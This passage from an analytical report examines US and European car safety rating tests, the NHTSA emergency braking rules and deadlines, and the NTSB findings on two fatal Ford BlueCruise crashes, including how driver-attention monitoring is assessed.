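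NHTSA does one run per condition, and a car that fails any run does not get the mark. A car that touches the stopped dummy at 100 km/h gets the same result as one that hits it at 40 km/h. Older procedures allowed a car to pass with five good runs out of seven. In comments on the blind spot tests, Toyota asked NHTSA to tolerate one failed run so that a fluke would not misclassify a car. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked for a statistical analysis to set the number of runs. NHTSA answered that repeated runs inherently allow some failures, and that no failure is acceptable in such ideal conditions. The first claim isn't quite right, since the agency could require seven passes in seven runs. Cost probably mattered more, since single runs cut the blind spot warning test from a proposed 70 runs to 20.

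Suppose an AEB system has the same independent chance of failing each of its 36 runs. If that chance is 1 percent, the car still misses the mark about 30 percent of the time, which supports Toyota's point. If it is 8 percent, the car earns the mark about one time in 20. Passing all 36 runs is good evidence that a system doesn't fail often, but it can't distinguish a system that fails once in 50 approaches from one that fails once in 1,000.

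### Whose results they are

Carmakers supply much of the evidence. Each year NHTSA asks them for information on their new models, and if a carmaker attests that a model passes a given test, the model gets the checkmark for it. NHTSA also has contract laboratories test a selection of models to check the carmakers' claims.

Euro NCAP uses carmakers' figures too, but spot-checks them before it publishes a score. NHTSA's mark may be based only on the carmaker's attestation. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) also allows a 2026 result to carry over to 2027 if no hardware or software change has affected the system's performance.

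### The one-year postponement

The new tests were due to start with the 2026 model year. In September 2025, the month that model year began, NHTSA delayed them until 2027. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the delay followed a request from a group representing nearly all major carmakers.

That group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had written to the agency in April to complain that carmakers had less than a year to redesign models, buy equipment and book test tracks. It also pointed out that NHTSA had not published the procedure for another new test, which measures how badly the front of a car injures a pedestrian it hits. NHTSA accepted both points and added that it needed time to update its website, build two databases and finish trial runs of the new tests on 2025 models.

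The missing procedure was a good reason to delay the pedestrian injury test, but a weaker reason to delay the assistance tests, whose procedures NHTSA had published with the December 2024 decision. The agency in effect conceded this by offering early checkmarks to any 2026 model whose maker attested that it passed the new assistance tests, but none for pedestrian injury. The delay therefore made the new tests optional for a year, and carmakers whose models would not pass could ignore them.

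The National Consumers League objected that "safety delayed is safety denied". NHTSA acknowledged that the programme's last major upgrade dated from the 2011 model year.

In their letter, the carmakers also objected to the pass/fail format. They argued that buyers could not tell a very good system from one that barely passes, and that carmakers would have little reason to make small improvements. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful, but replied that buyers can count checkmarks and that the marks had worked. The share of vehicles with FCW that met NHTSA's criteria rose from about 6 percent in 2011 to 92 percent in 2023. For crash imminent braking, it rose from under 5 percent in 2017 to over 80 percent of 2023 models.

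Those are large changes, but the checkmarks don't account for all of them. Over the same years, 20 carmakers were fulfilling a voluntary commitment to fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), they met it for vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds several years earlier and for those of up to 10,000 pounds this year. The figures show that a pass/fail mark doesn't prevent improvement, but it is harder to tell how much improvement the mark causes.

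### The mandatory standard for emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 also sets a legal minimum for AEB. Congress ordered the standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued the final rule in May 2024, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). New cars must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead in track tests at up to 62 mph. From there up to about 90 mph, AEB must still activate, but the car does not have to stop in time. A car at 90 mph has roughly twice the kinetic energy it has at 62. For pedestrians, Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, gives the upper limit for activation as 45 mph.

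The 62 mph limit is 100 km/h, the top speed in the new rating test. NHTSA planned this overlap so that carmakers could design one system that would earn the checkmark and meet the standard. The AEB checkmark is therefore an early indication of which cars are ready for the law. Once the standard applies, the checkmark will add little information, because nearly every new car should earn it. By contrast, the frontal crash rating that GAO described in 2005 used a higher speed than the legal test.

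Large carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule, but that deadline may change. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers, in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, this is only a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change. The agency had signalled the extension in March, in a status report to the federal appeals court hearing a challenge to the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, describes that case as on hold.

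NHTSA says it extended the deadline because AEB systems had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light in its preliminary rating tests of 2025 models. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, points out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the industry had more than five years to prepare.

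Both sides can be right about the facts, because fitting AEB is much easier than making it stop a car from 62 mph every time. They disagree about whether to move the deadline, which many current cars would miss, or hold carmakers to it. The test results matter more to a buyer than the date. A car sold today "with AEB" may well hit a stopped vehicle at highway speed, and selling such a car will remain legal for at least another two and a half years.

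### The Model Y passes

In May 2026, NHTSA announced that the Tesla Model Y was the first car to pass under the expanded programme. The announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*, covers 2026 Model Ys built on or after 12 November 2025. These cars passed the tests for all four added functions and met the criteria for the original four.

The Model Y's eight passes do not establish that it can stop for a stationary car from 100 km/h. The announcement lists emergency braking only among the original criteria, as crash imminent braking and dynamic brake support. A 2026 model that passes the tougher AEB test is entitled to a separate AEB mark in addition to those two, and the announcement doesn't mention one. NHTSA also did not specify whether the pedestrian result covers darkness as well as daylight, or whether Tesla or a contract laboratory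 ran the tests.

As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a second car that passes all eight tests. *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from ten carmakers that met new pedestrian criteria for 2027, but those criteria concern pedestrian protection in a crash, so a car can do well on them without braking for pedestrians.

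When it announced the Model Y's result, NHTSA was also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving for possible defects. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is partial automation, though it also makes turns and works on city streets. The agency opened the investigation, which covered about 2.4 million Teslas, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A year later, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that Teslas using the system had run red lights or driven into the wrong lane.

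An investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect, and these investigations cover many cars much older than the one that passed. NHTSA's praise for Tesla is consistent with its investigations of the company because the two concern different things. The pedestrian test shows that a Model Y traveling at up to 60 km/h on a dry track brakes for a dummy that crosses in front of it. Investigators want to know whether a Tesla that is driving itself through glare detects its loss of visibility, and whether its driver has time to react. None of the 188 runs in the new tests measures either. For the blind spot intervention test, the laboratory switches off ACC and lane centering if it can.

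A buyer could easily mistake NHTSA's announcement for an official endorsement of Full Self-Driving, which the tests did not cover. The agency announced a pass in its "Advanced Driver Assistance System" tests, and Morrison said that the result showed "the lifesaving potential of driver assistance technologies." Full Self-Driving is also a driver assistance system in the ordinary sense of the words, and probably the one that most people associate with a Tesla. NHTSA does not rate Ford's BlueCruise either, though it has also investigated that system.

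### Plans for driver monitoring

NHTSA can add a function to its list only if there is a known safety need, existing designs can address it, those designs could improve safety, and there is an objective test. Partial automation would have trouble meeting the third condition, since Mueller concluded that nobody knows whether it improves safety. That is a reason to leave it off the list, because a checkmark is a recommendation and NHTSA would be recommending something with no demonstrated benefit. But NHTSA could grade partial automation without recommending it, as Euro NCAP has done with highway assistance, and a grade is most useful when carmakers sell a system widely and its effect is uncertain.

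The roadmap for 2024 to 2033 that NHTSA adopted with the new tests included monitoring drivers for distraction and drowsiness. It scheduled research until 2027, a request for comments in 2028, a decision in 2029 and a start in the last quarter of 2031, with 2032 models. Ratings for crash avoidance, rather than checkmarks, were due in late 2027, along with a new overall rating.

A later GAO report on how well drivers understand these systems recommended that NHTSA finalise its roadmap and tell the public about its progress. In August 2026, NHTSA proposed a replacement roadmap for 2026 to 2035. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*, the replacement would delay the crash avoidance rating by one year and the new overall rating by two, and would start drowsiness monitoring with 2036 models. The first version would have started drowsiness monitoring four years earlier. Euro NCAP already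 scores driver monitoring in both its stars and its Assisted Driving grade.

NHTSA is still adding tests of crash-avoidance functions. In May 2026 it proposed a test of rear automatic braking, which stops a reversing car before it hits someone. It later extended the comment period to 26 August at the carmakers' request (NHTSA, 2026). Neither roadmap covers how well a car centres itself in its lane or follows traffic.

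## Test scenarios and the fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E electric SUVs hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, was steering both cars and controlling their speed, and neither car braked. The fullest account is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The Mach-E had good ratings, so the crashes are a useful check on whether rating tests resemble fatal crashes.

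BlueCruise's hands-free mode lets a driver with a subscription take her hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on limited-access highways that Ford has approved. On other roads, she has to keep her hands on the wheel, and the system works at up to 113 mph. Both cars were in hands-free mode.

### The ratings the car had

Consumer Reports ranked BlueCruise first among partial automation systems in January 2023 and again that October, when it compared 17 systems. Consumer Reports' *Ford’s BlueCruise Remains CR’s Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System* gives BlueCruise 84 points, ahead of General Motors' Super Cruise with 75 and Mercedes-Benz's system with 72. Testers put each system through 40 tests on a track in Connecticut and a 50-mile loop of public roads, and scored it out of ten in each of five categories.

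| Category | BlueCruise | Super Cruise | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and performance | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Keeping the driver engaged | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Ease of use | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Clear when safe to use | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Unresponsive driver | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Mercedes-Benz had the best marks for how the system drove, but BlueCruise beat it by a wide margin on keeping the driver engaged and showing when the system is safe to use. For capabilities, the testers judged how well lane centering kept the car in the middle of the lane and how smoothly and intuitively ACC adjusted speed behind other cars. Smooth following is weak evidence of how a car will respond to a stationary vehicle ahead. According to the NTSB, neither Consumer Reports nor IIHS evaluates ACC performance.

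Consumer Reports qualified its ranking by warning that many of these systems can make drivers complacent, which becomes dangerous when the car meets something it can't handle, such as road works or an emergency vehicle.

Euro NCAP assessed the European Mach-E twice. In October 2021 it gave the car five stars, and its *Ford, Hyundai and Toyota Lead the Way* (2021) reported that the car's AEB "showed good performance" in tests with other vehicles. A month later, Euro NCAP graded the car's highway assistance Good, the second-highest grade. Of the seven cars in Euro NCAP's *Auto-Off* (2021), only the BMW iX3 got Very Good.

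According to Euro NCAP's *Ford Mustang Mach-E Co-Pilot360* (2021), the car scored 69 percent for Assistance Competence and 83 percent for Safety Backup, a total of about 152 points. A Very Good grade requires 160. Euro NCAP assessed a version that checked the driver's attention only through the steering wheel, so the grade does not cover hands-free driving. Euro NCAP also called the name Co-Pilot360 inappropriate because it suggests that the system can do more than it can.

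NHTSA tested the Mach-E's crash-avoidance functions but did not rate BlueCruise. The NTSB reports that forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) on the 2022 model performed well in tests by NHTSA, IIHS and Euro NCAP.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 and following directions to a charging station. BlueCruise was holding his Ford Mach-E in the centre lane at about 75 mph, where the limit was 70. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, and the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph. The Honda overturned and its driver died. The Ford driver had minor injuries.

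The Ford driver had time to react. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed, and hard braking would have stopped the car in about 210 feet. The Honda's tail lights were probably on, and its hazard lights may have been flashing. The driver of a Chevrolet at least five seconds ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and moved quickly into the next lane. But a stationary car is hard to recognise at night, because its lights look much like a moving car's until they start to grow in the driver's view. Traffic was also sparse, so nobody would have expected a stopped car.

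The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. Police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking, and he knew the car and BlueCruise well.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The contributing factors were that the Ford's systems, including AEB, could not detect and respond to the Honda, and that the Honda was in the centre lane.

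### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, a Toyota Prius broke down in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius, and both cars then struck a Toyota Corolla passing in the next lane. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out. Both men died, and the Ford driver had minor injuries.

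The Ford driver, a 23-year-old woman, had been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis at some point and was probably holding a phone.

Moments earlier, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her had swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Without the Genesis in the way, she could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet, about five seconds away at her speed and nearly eight at 45 mph. Her car recorded sensor data for only the last two seconds, so the NTSB could not determine whether this was a cut-out, in which the Genesis would have revealed the Elantra at the last moment. The San Antonio crash was not a cut-out, because the Chevrolet had left the lane too early.

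The probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. The NTSB again identified overreliance on BlueCruise, this time along with misuse. The contributing factors were her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise, which allowed that speed.

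The NTSB listed the failure of AEB as a contributing factor only in San Antonio. For Philadelphia, it put more weight on speed, concluding that at 45 mph FCW and AEB would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. The San Antonio crash is also better evidence about BlueCruise, because a sober driver who understood the system stopped watching an easy stretch of road. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and had a phone in her hand, and she might well have crashed without BlueCruise.

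The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA can order a recall. NHTSA opened a defect investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024 because of the two crashes. In January 2025 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, the deeper stage of an investigation, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es.

### Why ACC did not slow the cars

Ford designed the cars' ACC not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, and both cars were travelling faster than that. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the rule does not apply to a car that ACC has tracked as it brakes to a halt in a queue.

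That distinction makes the rule hard for a driver to discover. If her car has stopped smoothly behind braking traffic hundreds of times, she has good reason to think it will stop for cars that are already stopped. Ford's owner's manual warns that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but the NTSB found that the manual does not mention the 65 mph rule.

Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice because of false alarms. Signs, overpasses and bridge supports can look like stationary vehicles to the sensors, and a car that brakes for one of them on a fast road may be hit from behind. The faster the car is going, the further ahead it has to identify objects, and the more often it will misidentify them.

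The physics supports part of this. Radar measures well how quickly the gap to an object is closing. For any stationary object, the gap closes at the car's own speed, so a parked car and a sign above the road give similar readings. ACC also needs more distance than emergency braking. At about 5 m/s², the most that Euro NCAP counts as ACC braking, a car needs around 110 metres to stop from 75 mph, compared with 12 metres from 25 mph.

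Stopped cars are also rare compared with roadside objects. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes one confusing object every mile and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 10,000 miles. If its sensors mistake one in 1,000 of those objects for a vehicle, it will brake unnecessarily ten times for each time it brakes for a real obstacle.

Ford had a good reason to be cautious about braking, but that does not explain why it let drivers go hands-free at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the car steered itself while its ACC did not respond to any vehicle that had never moved. Ford could have kept this rule and capped hands-free driving at 65 mph, though that would have made BlueCruise less attractive on roads with a 70 mph limit. It could at least have told drivers about the rule. The NTSB recommended that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines for carmakers that include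 maximum speeds for partial automation, based on what the whole system can do.

### Why emergency braking did not act

Without help from ACC, the cars still had AEB, which was switched on in both. Ford says in the manual that AEB can detect moving and stationary vehicles at any speed the car can reach, but warns that it may perform worse in conditions such as darkness.

The Mach-E's AEB combines radar and camera data. The system rates its confidence that there is a hazard from 0 to 5, and AEB brakes only at 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night, particularly when other vehicles are manoeuvring nearby. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the car's FCW and AEB could do.

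The Philadelphia car's data show how little the system detected.

| Seconds before impact | What the combined sensors reported |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 | A stationary vehicle 8 metres ahead, confidence 0 |
| Under 0.2 | The system requests a collision warning |

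The camera never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection 0.4 seconds before impact came from the radar alone. A warning that late was useless, and the NTSB could not tell whether the driver received it.

Requiring the radar and camera to agree was therefore not the only problem. If AEB had acted on the radar alone and braked as hard as possible 0.4 seconds before impact, it would have reduced the impact speed by less than 9 mph. To prevent this crash, the sensors had to detect the Elantra much earlier, and a lower confidence threshold might not have achieved that.

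Less data is available from the San Antonio crash. The equivalent module recorded nothing, and the NTSB could not find out why. Other recorders show that AEB was on and never requested braking, but nobody knows whether the system failed to detect the Honda or detected it and filtered it out.

### Test speeds and crash speeds

All three organisations that tested the Mach-E's AEB included a stopped vehicle in their tests, but at much lower speeds than in the crashes. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, and so does its braking distance.

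| Test with a stopped vehicle when the cars were made | Top speed (mph) | Energy in San Antonio, as a multiple of the test | Energy in Philadelphia, as a multiple of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, AEB | 25 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| IIHS, AEB | 25 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| NHTSA, FCW | 45 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Euro NCAP | 50 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

A car whose brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it at 1 g, about the limit on a dry road, needs 28 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 210 feet from 74.7 mph. At the higher speed, the system must therefore confirm the obstacle from more than seven times as far away. The NTSB called the failure of FCW and AEB in the two crashes "not unexpected".

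Better performance in these tests would not have been much reassurance about ACC either. Under Ford's rule, the ACC may respond to a stationary car at 64 mph but will ignore the same car at 66. No test below the threshold could have revealed this, although it is normally reasonable to expect a car that does very well at 50 mph to do fairly well at 60.

### The European tests at motorway speed

One set of tests covered the speeds of the two Mach-E crashes, which were about 120 and 117 km/h. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems* (2020), the laboratory drove cars with ACC and lane centering switched on towards a stationary dummy car at 70 to 130 km/h. Euro NCAP published results for highway assistance in 2018 and tested the Mach-E's system in 2021, although the NTSB dates Euro NCAP's first evaluation of ACC to 2024.

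Euro NCAP reported in 2021 that the Mach-E's ACC avoided a collision in most scenarios, but the car needed AEB in the more critical tests with stopped vehicles, cut-ins and cut-outs. The car earned 28.5 of the 40 points for ACC and 39.8 of the 50 for collision avoidance. The European car may have had different software from the American one, but if it followed the same 65 mph rule, its ACC would not have responded to the stationary car in the three fastest runs, at 110, 120 and 130 km/h.

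The car still got a Good. It scored 71.8 for Vehicle Assistance and 69.1 for Driver Engagement, and only the lower score counts under the balance principle, so a perfect ACC result would not have changed its total. Buyers could not tell from the grade how the car handled stationary vehicles. They could learn from the data sheet that it relied on emergency braking in the hardest of these tests, but not that it might fail at night, because Euro NCAP runs its car-to-car tests in daylight.

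Euro NCAP knew that driver-assistance systems in general had trouble with stationary vehicles. According to the trade publication Just Auto, Euro NCAP said that highway assistance generally copes very well with slower or braking vehicles, but that systems differ more when the vehicle ahead has stopped. Euro NCAP found that cut-ins and cut-outs were even harder for the systems.

The Philadelphia crash may have been a cut-out. The NTSB writes that Euro NCAP's newer cut-out tests go no faster than 90 km/h (56 mph), reveal a moving vehicle rather than a stationary one, and have never included a Mach-E. The maximum speed is correct, and the Philadelphia crash involved about 1.7 times the energy of the fastest test. But the revealed car is stationary in both the 2020 and 2026 protocols, and the Mach-E did undergo cut-out tests in 2021. The tests were therefore more like the crash than the NTSB's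 description suggests, though they were run at lower speeds and in better light.

### What earlier braking would have done

The NTSB calculated how much braking could have helped even if it came too late to prevent a crash. It started with 62 mph, the highest speed at which the new federal standard will require AEB to avoid a collision. Assuming 1 g of braking and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up, a car at that speed must start braking at least 146 feet away to stop in time. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking at the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph.

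A simple calculation gives a slightly higher figure. At 62 mph, a car covers 18 feet during the 0.2 seconds and needs another 128 feet to stop, which makes 146. At 74 mph, or 108.5 feet per second, the delay uses up 22 feet and leaves 124 for braking:

impact speed = √(108.5² − 2 × 32.2 × 124) ≈ 61.5 feet per second, or about 42 mph

This assumes no braking during the 0.2 seconds. If the braking force instead builds steadily over that time, the car loses some speed early and hits at about 38 mph. The NTSB's figure lies between the two results, so the difference comes from how one models the build-up of braking force.

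In either case the benefit is large. In a study of US crash data cited by the NTSB, Doecke and colleagues estimated the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent for an impact at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. In San Antonio, braking that began at 146 feet would probably have saved the victim, who was sitting in his car with his seat belt on.

It is less clear whether the standard would have helped in the Philadelphia crash. The two victims were outside their cars or getting out, so an estimate for ordinary rear-end collisions is a poor guide to their chances of survival. The example also assumes that the car has detected the obstacle from 146 feet. At 72 mph, that is about 1.4 seconds before impact, when the Ford's sensors were not detecting any vehicle. The standard would not guarantee a large reduction in speed either, because above 62 mph it only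 requires AEB to activate, and the NTSB calls the benefit at those speeds speculative.

### Truck trailers

Besides the gap on stationary cars at high speed, Euro NCAP's 2026 ACC tests use no trucks or trailers as obstacles, so a system can earn full marks for ACC without showing that it recognises them.

Some of the earliest known deaths under partial automation were in collisions with trailers. The first such fatal crash that the NTSB investigated was in Williston, Florida, in 2016, when a Tesla drove under the side of a trailer crossing the road. Another Tesla did the same in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. From the side, a trailer is a long flat surface with a gap underneath, which looks very different from the back of a car. Hitting one is also unusually dangerous because the car's bonnet can pass beneath it. The first solid contact is then at windscreen height, and the structures that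 normally absorb a frontal impact do little.

A laboratory can learn very little from a dummy car about how a driver-assistance system responds to trailers, whatever the speed of the test. Faster tests would help with stationary cars, but trailers need their own test target.

### Whether programmes should test rarer crashes

No programme can test every combination of speed, road, light and obstacle in which cars crash. Each run costs money, and results are useful to buyers only if every model takes the same tests, so it makes sense to begin with the most common crashes. In its protocol for testing AEB between cars, Euro NCAP explains that the collisions it starts with make up over a quarter of all crashes. It adds that similar ones happen on faster roads when a distracted driver fails to notice that the traffic ahead has stopped.

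This is a reasonable defence for leaving out trailers, but a weaker one for stationary cars, which were already in every programme's tests. The laboratories could have covered the San Antonio crash by running an existing test at a higher speed and in the dark.

Crash frequency alone also doesn't show how much harm crashes cause. According to estimates cited by the NTSB, a rear-end collision at 74 mph is more than 76 times as likely to cause a serious or fatal injury as one at 39 mph. High-speed collisions could therefore be 76 times rarer and still seriously injure or kill as many people. A programme that chooses its tests only by how often crashes happen will concentrate on minor ones. Those tests may suit someone who pays for repairs, but they are less useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the car will keep her alive.

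Faster tests reward carmakers for making AEB more sensitive, which makes it brake more often when there is no hazard. A programme that raises its test speeds should therefore also test for false braking at those speeds. NHTSA already tests for false braking with a steel plate, but not with road signs or bridges.

IIHS raised its top test speed from 25 to 43 mph in 2025, and NHTSA's new AEB tests go up to 62 mph. The San Antonio crash had about 1.4 times the energy of NHTSA's fastest run and almost nine times that of the old 25 mph test. But NHTSA tests AEB, not ACC, and 62 mph is still below the speed at which Ford's ACC stopped responding to stationary vehicles.

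## Driver attention in tests and on the road

When neither ACC nor AEB responded to the stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, only the drivers could have prevented the crashes. Carmakers sell partial automation on the condition that a person catches whatever the car misses, so how often these cars crash depends on how often they meet something they can't handle and how often the driver misses it too.

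A better system doesn't reduce crashes if its driver's attention drops enough to offset the improvement. If a car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, and its driver misses one in 100 of these hazards, it crashes once per million miles. A car that meets such a hazard only once every 50,000 miles has the same crash rate if its driver relaxes and misses one in 20. These numbers are invented, but Euro NCAP's balance principle for highway assistance is based on the same reasoning.

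### Why supervising is hard

People supervise automation poorly for two reasons. Their vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, fades when nothing happens. They also become complacent, checking a machine less because it has worked well so far. The NTSB reviewed decades of research from several industries and concluded that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation.

Complacency is partly a reasonable response to experience. A driver who uses the first car in the example for 1,000 miles a month will go ten months, on average, between hazards that it can't handle. Every time she looks away and nothing happens, she learns that looking away is safe. The driver in the San Antonio crash had driven his Mach-E nearly 12,000 miles since buying it new and understood BlueCruise, so more instruction would probably not have helped him much.

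Expectation also affects what people see. In a 2019 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, people watched very short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds to spot hazards with 80 percent accuracy, and older ones about 0.45 seconds. In a 2022 study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, only 1 percent of scenes contained a hazard, and participants missed 57 percent of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious. Participants watched clips in a laboratory rather than driving, but a driver on a quiet motorway meets a stopped car far less often than once in 100 glances.

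The length of a glance away matters too. Horrey and Wickens tested this in a driving simulator where people steered and braked for themselves. As the driver looked back at the road, a hazard appeared, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After looking inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After looking for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and sometimes collided. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels 55 feet in that extra half second.

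A driver can also disengage without looking away. The NTSB distinguishes mind-wandering, which happens when there is too little to attend to, from deliberate misuse, such as playing a phone game, as a driver did before an earlier fatal crash in Mountain View, California. A camera that tracks gaze can detect much of the misuse, but it is far less useful against mind-wandering because the driver may be looking straight ahead.

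### The last 30 seconds in San Antonio

In hands-free mode, BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car alerts him, usually with a message and a chime. If he still doesn't look back, the alerts escalate, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

The car in San Antonio stored where its driver was looking during the five seconds before impact. The NTSB lists six glances.

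| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second out of the five. Each look was too short for him to recognise a stationary car, but Ford's system counted any forward look of at least 0.2 seconds as a return to the road and restarted its five-second timer. It gave no alert in those five seconds and classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

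None of his looks at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single glance. Ford's timer limited the length of each look away, but not the share of time a driver could spend looking away.

He had also received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. The NTSB puts his total time looking away at 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The 14-second minimum is slightly too high because it includes the whole lapse before the first alert, most of which fell outside those 30 seconds. Without the portion that fell outside, the minimum is about ten seconds.

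The alert eight seconds before impact came early enough for the driver to stop, because the Honda was still nearly 900 feet ahead, about four times the Ford's stopping distance. The alerts did not escalate, so the driver presumably looked up, which made the alert a success by the system's measure, and then went back to the screen.

After the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB found that the camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object in the same line of sight.

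The NTSB nevertheless considers Ford's monitoring, which uses both gaze and steering input, better than systems that only measure force on the steering wheel. It recommended that Ford warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and that NHTSA require such warnings in all new cars with partial automation.

### How Euro NCAP tests driver monitoring

Euro NCAP assesses driver monitoring for both the star rating and the Assisted Driving grade. For the stars, it divides the 25 points among seven states in which a driver might be unfit to drive or inattentive.

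| State | Definition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds | 5 |
| Short distraction | Repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds | 5 |
| Phone use | Repeated glances at a phone | 5 |
| Impairment | Drowsiness, or the effects of alcohol or drugs | 4 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 2 |
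| Unresponsive driver | Eyes not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or closed for 6 seconds or more | 2 |

The protocol covers drivers who look away by turning the head, moving only the eyes or leaning over, for example towards a passenger's footwell. Eye movements are harder to detect because the face still points forwards. To pass for one type of movement, the car must detect the driver looking at every listed location. Half of the points for phone use require the car to detect a phone in harder positions, such as close to the driver's view of the road.

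When a driver looks at something unrelated to driving, a car earns half the points by showing a warning, with a sound or vibration, as soon as it classifies the driver as distracted. To earn the other half, it must also prepare for a late reaction, mainly by making FCW or AEB act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. A car at 120 km/h travels less than seven metres in that time. When the driver looks at mirrors or instruments, which drivers need to check, all the points are for this earlier response, and the car doesn't have to warn.

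The car should also warn a drowsy or sleeping driver, and the warning for sleep must be more urgent than the one for distraction. Euro NCAP gives points for detecting alcohol or drugs but sets no detailed requirements for the warning. If the driver is unresponsive, the car must keep its lane and its distance from traffic while slowing to a stop or to less than 10 km/h. It must begin this within five seconds of starting a distinct warning. If a driver looked away and never looked back, a car that took the full time allowed at each step would begin to slow after about 11 seconds: three to detect the distraction, three to conclude that the driver was unresponsive and five of warnings.

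Much of the evidence comes from the carmaker, which submits a file showing that the monitoring works for drivers from their teens to 80, of all skin tones, and with beards or glasses, in anything from bright daylight to near darkness. The laboratory then spot-checks several of the driver states.

For the Assisted Driving grade, Euro NCAP applies the same definitions of distraction while ACC and lane centering are on. If something completely blocks the camera that monitors the driver, the assistance must switch off within ten seconds. Systems that infer hands on the wheel only from steering force get no points for detecting hands.

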